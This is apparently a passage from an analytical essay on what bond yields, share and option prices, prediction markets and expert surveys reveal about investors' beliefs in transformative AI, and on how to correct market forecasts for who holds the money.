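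Andrews and Farboodi themselves doubt the simple reading. It assumes that people can insure each other against every risk, so that one typical saver can represent everyone, an assumption they call implausible. It also doesn't explain why yields didn't rise around the slower releases. They suggest those releases were still mildly good news about AI. On another Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around slower releases and 1.3 around faster ones. But nearly all of those changes came in 2022 and 2023, before the forecast settled above 95%.

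### Open and closed models

The choice of labs may also matter. All four keep the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of their flagship models private. Other developers, such as Meta and DeepSeek, have published theirs, so anyone can download and modify the models.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) compared the releases of 24 closed models and 23 open ones. Over 15 trading days on either side of a release, 30-year Treasury yields fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points for closed models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 percentage points for open ones. Across all the releases together, the effect was close to zero. Investors' beliefs might therefore have changed little over the whole series, which would remove the implausible total.

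In some tests, the rise in yields around open model releases was hard to distinguish from chance, but the difference between open and closed models was more reliable. Björkegren also checked whether yields responded differently to better models, models closer to the frontier, or models from Chinese labs. None of these mattered as much as whether the weights were open.

Nor did the change in Metaculus forecasts, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's main result. They added 14 Meta and DeepSeek releases to their list and still found that yields fell around the faster ones, though with less statistical significance. With only a few dozen dates, either split could be partly due to luck.

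If the difference is real, expected AI progress alone can't easily explain it, since open and closed models use much the same technology. Investors may also care who will profit from that technology. A better closed model mainly benefits its owner, while a better open one lets many firms build their own products, and they may need to borrow to do so.

### When the gains go to other people

Suppose shareholders consume 40% of an economy's output and workers consume the other 60%. Shareholders expect AI to raise their consumption by 20% next year, while workers expect theirs to fall by 1%. Total consumption would grow by 7.4%. With impatience of 1% and a curvature of one, the rule gives a yield of 8.4% for the whole economy. But a worker who expects to consume 1% less is willing to save at a yield of zero.

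At that yield, shareholders would want to borrow heavily because they expect to be much richer next year. Unless something limited their borrowing, it would drive the yield up towards 8.4%. For example, lenders might refuse to accept future AI profits as collateral, or shareholders might find those profits too uncertain to borrow against.

Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* summarizes the main results of a 2026 model by the economist Caleb Maresca, in which AI automates most human labor. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the risk-free interest rate falls to nearly zero, and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. In Andrews and Farboodi's explanation of the mechanism, AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets, and the people whose saving sets bond yields may end up consuming less.

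In a market in this state, investors could be confident of 11% growth, yet an analyst using the ordinary rule would see the low yields as proof that they had dismissed it.

Björkegren's results fit this account if investors expect closed models to concentrate the gains and open ones to spread them. Share prices did not rise around releases, which seems to count against the account because shareholders are supposed to gain. But when investors demand a higher return on shares, prices fall, which could cancel out the effect of higher expected profits.

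Caballero's model gives a related reason for low rates, which is that AI makes rich people richer and they save more of what they gain. In this model, rates can be low even if bondholders don't expect any loss of their own.

### When growth makes government debt safer

The accounts so far assume that the payments on Treasury bonds are completely safe. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) argues that investors see some risk in those payments and that AI could reduce it.

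One argument starts with the government's budget. If annual productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points lower for a decade, tax revenue would fall by $572 billion, but mandatory spending, such as pensions and health care, would fall by only $43 billion. Faster growth would raise revenue by much more than mandatory spending, leaving most of the extra revenue available to repay debt. If annual growth were half a percentage point higher, federal debt would reach about 124% of GDP by 2055 instead of 172%.

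Faster growth also raises interest rates, which makes future surpluses worth less today. In their calculation, an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would add $2.5 trillion to the value of government debt if interest rates didn't change, but $1.3 trillion after accounting for higher rates. That $1.3 trillion is a gain of 4% on debt worth about $32 trillion. They estimate that yields would fall by about 0.7 points if investors took all of this into account, but elsewhere they give 1.01. The higher figure fits better with Chow and colleagues' estimate that a one-point change in yields changes the value of the average Treasury bond by about 4%.

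This explanation requires only small changes in investors' beliefs. Ten-year yields fell by an average of 0.09 percentage points over 15 days around each of 17 releases. Using the 0.7 figure, investors would have had to raise their growth forecasts by about 0.013 percentage points per release to cause that fall. Slightly more optimism about AI could therefore produce the kind of fall that looked like a loss of faith in it.

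The calculation depends heavily on the distant future. Official projections show the government running deficits over the next 30 years worth $12.5 trillion today, so investors must expect it to make up the difference after 2055. Congress could also give away the extra revenue, as it did with the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003. And if AI replaces workers, the government will lose the taxes on their wages, so this account is hard to reconcile with Maresca's.

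The market evidence is mostly against the idea that AI news makes a US default less likely. If it did, the price of insuring against a default should fall, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in the price of five-year credit default swaps, which provide this insurance. They also expected the gap between corporate and Treasury yields to widen if only the government became safer, but it didn't widen around the faster releases. This second test is weaker because good news about AI could make companies safer too.

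Christensen and Rudebusch's estimates of the natural rate are another problem for Kung and colleagues' safer-debt explanation, which works through lower inflation, a smaller premium for holding long-term bonds, and greater demand for Treasuries as a convenient safe asset. The natural rate excludes all three by design, yet estimates of it five to ten years ahead also fell around the releases. Inflation-protected yields for the same future years fell about twice as far, by 0.63 points in the three-day windows, so safer government debt could explain roughly half of the fall in these yields. Christensen and Rudebusch also see no support for the safer-debt explanation in broader data, such as saving rates and surveys of inflation expectations.

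### Borrowing to build data centers

AI can raise yields without changing anyone's forecast of the distant future, because data centers are expensive and companies borrow to build them. Meta, Oracle and other technology companies had raised $250 billion of debt so far in 2026, according to a Morgan Stanley figure cited in Traders Union's *AI debt boom lifts long-term U.S. Treasury yields*. In May, ordinary 30-year Treasury yields reached their highest level since 2007. An investor cited in Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) compared the spending to a federal stimulus package.

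De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026), in *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates*, identify three ways this borrowing could affect the Treasury market:

- Companies sell long-term bonds, which compete with Treasuries for the same investors' money.
- Private lenders often charge a floating rate, and swapping it for a fixed one leaves somebody else holding the same interest-rate risk as a long-term bond.
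- Technology companies may crowd out banks, which usually swap the fixed rates on their own bonds for floating ones and so add less of this risk.

The effect so far is probably small. In Christensen and Rudebusch's data on government budget news, the ten-year Treasury yield rose by about 0.03 percentage points for each increase in projected federal debt equal to 1% of GDP. If AI companies' debt has the same effect, $250 billion of it, or about 0.8% of GDP, raises the yield by less than 0.03 points. Borrowing $500 billion a year for five years would raise it by about a quarter of a point. An analyst who used the ordinary rule for 30-year yields would interpret an increase of that size as a 7% chance of transformative AI.

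Even that may be too high, because corporate bonds are an imperfect substitute for Treasuries. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) reports that yields on many large technology companies' bonds have moved further above Treasury yields since late 2025. The riskier the bonds look, the less they compete with government debt. The yearly cost of insuring Oracle's debt for five years rose from 0.3% to 1.5% within a year, so some investors presumably no longer treat it as a safe asset.

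The borrowing is some evidence about AI, since companies borrow partly because they expect large returns. But the lenders only need to expect repayment, and their willingness to lend for 30 years suggests, if anything, that they don't expect the world to end before the loans are due.

Federal Reserve officials disagree about AI's overall effect on interest rates. Governor Michael Barr expects AI to raise the natural rate, because firms will invest more and households that expect higher wages will save less. Kevin Warsh, who became chair in 2026, argues that AI lowers costs and inflation, which would let the Fed keep interest rates lower. If investors expect the Fed to act on Warsh's view, yields could fall even if Barr is right about investment. That expectation can't easily explain the falls in yields around model releases from 2023 to 2025, because Warsh was not yet chair.

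### Saving for a share of AI wealth

People might also save more because they want a larger share of what AI produces. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that expect AI to take over all human work. When it does, each household receives AI labor in proportion to its wealth, so one that is 10% richer than the others gets 10% more.

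More saving normally lowers interest rates, but here it raises them, because only productive capital counts towards a household's share. Money that it has lent to someone else doesn't count. Suppose a household has $100 of capital, its share of AI labor would be worth $200, and there is a 5% chance that the technology arrives next year. An extra dollar of capital would increase its share by 1%, or $2, so the dollar has an additional expected value of 10 cents. If capital also earns an ordinary return of 3%, the household won't lend for less than about 13%. (This ignores the fact that an extra dollar would matter less to a household that AI had made rich.)

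In the full model, one-year interest rates rise to 9.85% with Ajeya Cotra's timelines and 16.34% with those from Metaculus, compared with about 3% if wealth has no effect on who gets the AI labor. Thirty-year rates rise to more than 12%. The productive return on capital falls because households accumulate so much of it. The households in the model are identical and all save the same amount, so saving gives none of them an advantage over the others.

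In the model, households start by saving about 80% of the economy's output, which Maresca calls extreme. Nothing like this has happened, and the real yield in July 2026 was 3.05%, about a quarter of the model's 30-year rate. But every household in the model shares the same forecast, taken from people who follow AI closely, while most real savers have probably never considered transformative AI. The few who have could still push yields up slightly by selling bonds or borrowing to buy AI shares.

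Maresca's two models lead to opposite conclusions mainly because different people set the interest rate in each. In the 2025 model, anyone who buys a bond gives up a chance to own more AI, so they want a high yield. In the 2026 model, the bond buyers who set the rate won't share in the gains from AI and want protection against becoming poorer. Real bond markets contain both kinds of buyer, and nobody has measured how much each matters.

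### How optimists move yields without owning bonds

AI optimists own too few bonds to have much direct effect on yields, but their other decisions can lead other people to buy or issue bonds. When they bid up AI shares, existing shareholders become richer and may put some of the gains into Treasuries, which lowers yields. When they fund labs that order more computing power, cloud companies borrow to supply it, which raises yields. The optimists' spending may also convince workers that AI threatens their wages, and if those workers save more as a result, yields would fall.

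These effects can hide a real change in belief. If investors came to believe there was a 10% chance of transformative AI, the 30-year yield would rise by 0.35 percentage points under the ordinary rule. If worried workers and newly rich shareholders bought enough bonds to lower the yield by the same amount, an analyst would see no change and conclude that investors still thought transformative AI was impossible.

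The effects also work at different speeds, which may be why yields fall around model releases and still rise over the decade. Investors learn of a release within days, whereas companies take years to borrow money and build data centers. Christensen and Rudebusch's windows would capture a sudden rush into safe assets but miss most of the gradual borrowing. Between January 2020 and September 2025, the ten-year Treasury yield rose by more than three percentage points outside those windows. Borrowing for AI can explain only a small part of that rise, since much of it came before the AI boom began.

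## Correcting a market forecast for who holds the money

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if transformative AI arrives by 2040 trades at 20 cents. Optimists supply a fifth of the money and put the chance at 70%. If the price is the wealth-weighted belief, everyone else's probability, q, solves

0.20 = 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × q

which gives 7.5%. The optimists account for 14 of the 20 points. The calculation is easy, but it needs an ownership figure that analysts rarely have, and a guess at what the owners believe.

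| Optimists' share of the money | Everyone else's belief, if optimists believe 70% | Everyone else's belief, if optimists believe 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.4% | 16.7% |
| 20% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| 25% | 3.3% | 10% |
| 30% | impossible | 7.1% |

In the impossible case, the optimists' money would push the price above 20 cents even if everyone else thought the chance was zero, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong.

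Even complete trading records don't show who the optimists are. Polymarket, one of the two largest prediction markets, keeps public records of its trades. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) uses about 1.14 billion of them and finds that the top 1% of wallets, or trading accounts, account for 79.2% of financial participation. But one person can own several wallets, and the records don't show why someone made a purchase.

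An investor's weight in the market price also depends on the share of their money they bet, which can change. If everyone else stakes only half of what the Kelly rule prescribes, the optimists' fifth of the money carries a third of the weight, and q again falls below zero. After Situational Awareness lost money in July, Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund would put more emphasis on avoiding catastrophic losses, according to Hedgeweek. If it now bets less of its capital, it has less influence on prices, even if Aschenbrenner's beliefs haven't changed.

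### Price changes and matched assets

An analyst can partly avoid having to correct for who holds the money by studying how prices change after news about AI, as the studies of model releases do. If news raises every investor's probability of transformative AI by two points, the wealth-weighted price also rises by two points, however wealth is divided among them.

However, the same news can also make the optimists richer. If it raises their share of the money from 20% to 22%, the new price is

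0.22 × 72% + 0.78 × 9.5% = 23.25%

More than a third of the 3.25-point rise comes from the shift in wealth. Even a perfectly measured change doesn't determine the level, since a two-point rise could be from 5% to 7% or from 30% to 32%.

The result also depends on how long after an event the analyst reads the price. In early 2026, the US government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". A contract designed to track the company's value at its listing fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then recovered within a day or two, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. But on Polymarket, the chance that Anthropic would reach a valuation of $500 billion that year fell from 90% to 76% and recovered only to 83%.

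Forecasters can also compare assets that optimists own heavily with similar assets they barely own. Suppose two data-center companies would each be worth 400 if transformative AI arrives and 80 if it doesn't. The one that optimists favor trades at 128, which implies a 15% chance, and the other trades at 112, which implies 10%. The five-percentage-point difference is an estimate of the optimists' effect. Interest rates and extinction risk largely cancel out, as they do when comparing chip shares with the wider market.

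The weakness is that this assumes the companies are otherwise alike. If the favored company would be worth 16 more in either future, its price also implies 10%, and there is no distortion. Optimists who pick shares well will own companies that are worth more, so an analyst could easily mistake their skill for distortion.

Sales unrelated to the seller's beliefs would provide a cleaner test. Hedgeweek reports that Situational Awareness may reduce its Anthropic stake to rebalance its portfolio, even though Aschenbrenner remained very positive about the company's valuation at its listing price. If Anthropic's shares then fell relative to those of similar companies, that would be some evidence of how optimists' money affects the price. But the fund is small compared with Anthropic, and the most similar company, OpenAI, isn't listed yet.

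### What options reveal about extreme outcomes

In the 400/80 example, a price of 112 fits either a 10% chance of transformative AI, or a 2.5% chance of it plus a 20% chance that the business does very well and the share is worth 200. The price of an option to buy the share at 200 can distinguish between these beliefs. The option pays 200 if transformative AI arrives and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 20 if investors put the chance at 10% and 5 if they put it at 2.5%.

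Real shares can end up at any price, so analysts combine options to estimate the probability of a given price range. For a share that costs $139 today, someone could buy a call at $400 and sell one at $410. The pair pays $10 if the share ends above $410 and nothing if it ends below $400. If the pair costs 30 cents, the implied probability of a price above roughly $400 is 3%, ignoring interest. The economists Douglas Breeden and Robert Litzenberger showed in 1978 that the prices of options at every possible share price would give the implied probability of each outcome.

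These probabilities still depend on the discount factor. The 3% could reflect a belief of 5.8% if an extra dollar is worth half as much in the extreme outcome as in other outcomes, or 1.5% if it is worth twice as much. Such extreme options also trade thinly. If buyers offer 20 cents for the pair and sellers ask for 40, the implied probability is anywhere from 2% to 4%.

Most options on individual shares expire within about three years, so their prices can't directly forecast 2035. Those prices also still reflect the optimists' influence, because optimists buy options too. They are more useful for separating hopes of extraordinary profits from hopes of good ones, though a chipmaker could conceivably triple in value without transforming the economy.

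### Comparing prices with what people say

Surveys give a rich optimist no more weight than anyone else, but few of them ask about transformative AI. Among regular surveys of professional investors, Bank of America's monthly poll of fund managers comes closest. In October 2026 it covered 161 people who together managed $453 billion. About 45% expected an AI bubble in 2027 and 42% did not, according to 金融界's *美银调查拉响“拥挤警报”* (2026). Yet managers who held more technology shares than their benchmark outnumbered those who held fewer by 37 percentage points, the widest gap since August 2020. Some may have expected a bubble and planned to sell in time, though the totals don't show whether the managers who expected a bubble were also the ones holding extra technology shares.

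By November that gap had fallen to 12 points, the largest drop since 2006, according to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026). More than half of the managers expected at least one of the biggest cloud companies to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026) reports that the proportion who called an AI bubble the main risk to the world economy rose from 23% to 34%. These answers are about returns over the next few months or years, so a manager could expect both a bubble and a new industrial revolution.

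Surveys of experts come closer. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when most panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on nearly all useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. If it happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records on earlier forecasting questions, gave a median of 2047.

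The panel also rated AI's likely importance on a scale that puts agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in each group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year. According to Futurism's *Cloudy Forecast*, economists gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

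| Question | Who answered | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be at least as important as agriculture by 2040? | AI experts | 35% |
| Will most panelists agree that AGI exists by 2039? | AI experts | about 20% (80% × 25%) |
| Will AI progress be rapid by 2030? | Economists | 14% |
| How fast will the US economy grow if AI progress is rapid? | Experts | around 4% a year |

The experts gave a higher probability to AI as important as agriculture (35%) than to AGI (20%) at about the same date. Part of the reason may be that the 35% is an average, which a few very high answers can raise, while the 20% combines two medians. The inconsistency between the first and last rows is more important, because an analyst could use the same experts' answers to conclude that a market-based forecast of 10% is far too low if transformative AI is defined by comparison with agriculture, or too high if it requires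 30% growth.

The growth survey also suggests that not all optimists belong in the 70% group. A median forecast of 2.5% growth leaves room for a small chance of something extreme, but people who think explosive growth is likely would probably forecast more. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of its panel's forecasts fell far short of AI lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. An analyst who assumes that everyone at the labs agrees with their leaders will therefore subtract too much from the market price. If the optimists in the 20-cent example really believe 50%, everyone else believes 12.5% instead of 7.5%.

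### Prediction markets on AGI

Traders on the exchange Kalshi can bet directly on when OpenAI will announce that it has attained AGI. Prices in an undated listing, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, imply a 15% chance before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030.

These traders were forecasting a different event from the experts, who gave about a 20% chance by 2039, so the traders' much higher forecast doesn't necessarily mean they are more optimistic. The contract pays if OpenAI announces AGI, whether or not its system would meet the panel's definition. OpenAI could make the announcement for publicity, or avoid it for legal or commercial reasons. Jensen Huang's declaration about OpenAI's Astra model didn't count, because Huang runs Nvidia, not OpenAI.

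Few people trade these contracts. Around January 2026, total trading in Kalshi's AGI contracts was about $507,000, according to Solflare. Polymarket's contract on whether OpenAI would announce it had achieved AGI by the end of 2026 had attracted 504 traders and $78,000 by June, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*. It had only $9,139 of liquidity, the money available to trade against, so a bet of a few thousand dollars could have moved the price a long way. By comparison, traders had bet $1.8 million on whether Anthropic would have the best AI model at the end of June. The two exchanges together handle billions of dollars of bets a month, according to Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026).

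A distant payoff is part of the reason so little money goes into AGI. The buyers of "yes" and "no" together put up the $1 that the winner will collect. If that money earns nothing while they wait, and bonds yield 5% a year, $1 in ten years is worth only 61 cents today. Suppose neither plans to sell early and both care only about expected profit. They will then trade only if their probabilities differ by at least

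1.05¹⁰ − 1 = 63 percentage points

The optimists at 70% and the doubters at 7.5% wouldn't trade, even though they are 62.5 points apart. If the contract ended in one year, a five-point difference would be enough. An exchange can make them willing to trade on the longer contract by paying interest on the stakes, but that doesn't help optimists who expect money to be of little use to them after AGI arrives.

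The people who bet on prediction markets are also unusual. On Kalshi, men supplied 97% of trading volume and half of traders were under 30, according to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026). Yet the prices of its political contracts showed no obvious bias towards the views of those groups. A price is therefore not necessarily wrong because an unrepresentative group set it. But elections take place on known dates, and polls give traders plenty of evidence beforehand. Nobody can check the prices of long-term AGI contracts in the same way.

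### Whether the optimists deserve less weight

Ignoring the optimists in the 20-cent example gives a forecast of 7.5%. Treating the two groups as equally credible gives 38.75%, almost twice the market price. A correction should therefore lower the forecast only if the optimists deserve less than a fifth of the weight, and the weight they deserve depends on how well they forecast.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median forecasts of AI test scores were mostly good. They predicted a best score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the actual best was 40.7%. On a cybersecurity test they predicted 62%, and the best score was 82%. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and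 xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the total was $30.4 billion.

So even a group unusually optimistic about AI underestimated how much customers would pay for it, which supports giving optimists some weight. But the forecasters who expected those machines by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected them later, though the difference could easily be chance. The survey attracted people who follow AI closely, so it also can't show how their accuracy compares with that of ordinary fund managers.

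Other forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI's abilities. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated progress on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year, AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. AI could do 1.5-hour tasks at that success rate when the survey opened, and a model had reached 3.1 hours before it closed.

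However, specialist knowledge didn't give forecasters a clear advantage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts from 2022 on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, though the tournament covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI.

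Almost all of this evidence concerns what AI can do, or how much labs can sell, within about three years. In the growth survey, experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Suppose the optimists see an 87.5% chance of highly capable AI by 2040 and an 80% chance that it would then transform the economy, for a combined 70%. The doubters put the same two chances at 50% and 15%, for a combined 7.5%. If the optimists' record persuaded the doubters to accept the 87.5%, the doubters' combined forecast would rise only to about 13%. Most of the gap comes from the 80% and 15% estimates of whether highly capable AI would transform the economy, and none of these forecasting records tests either estimate.
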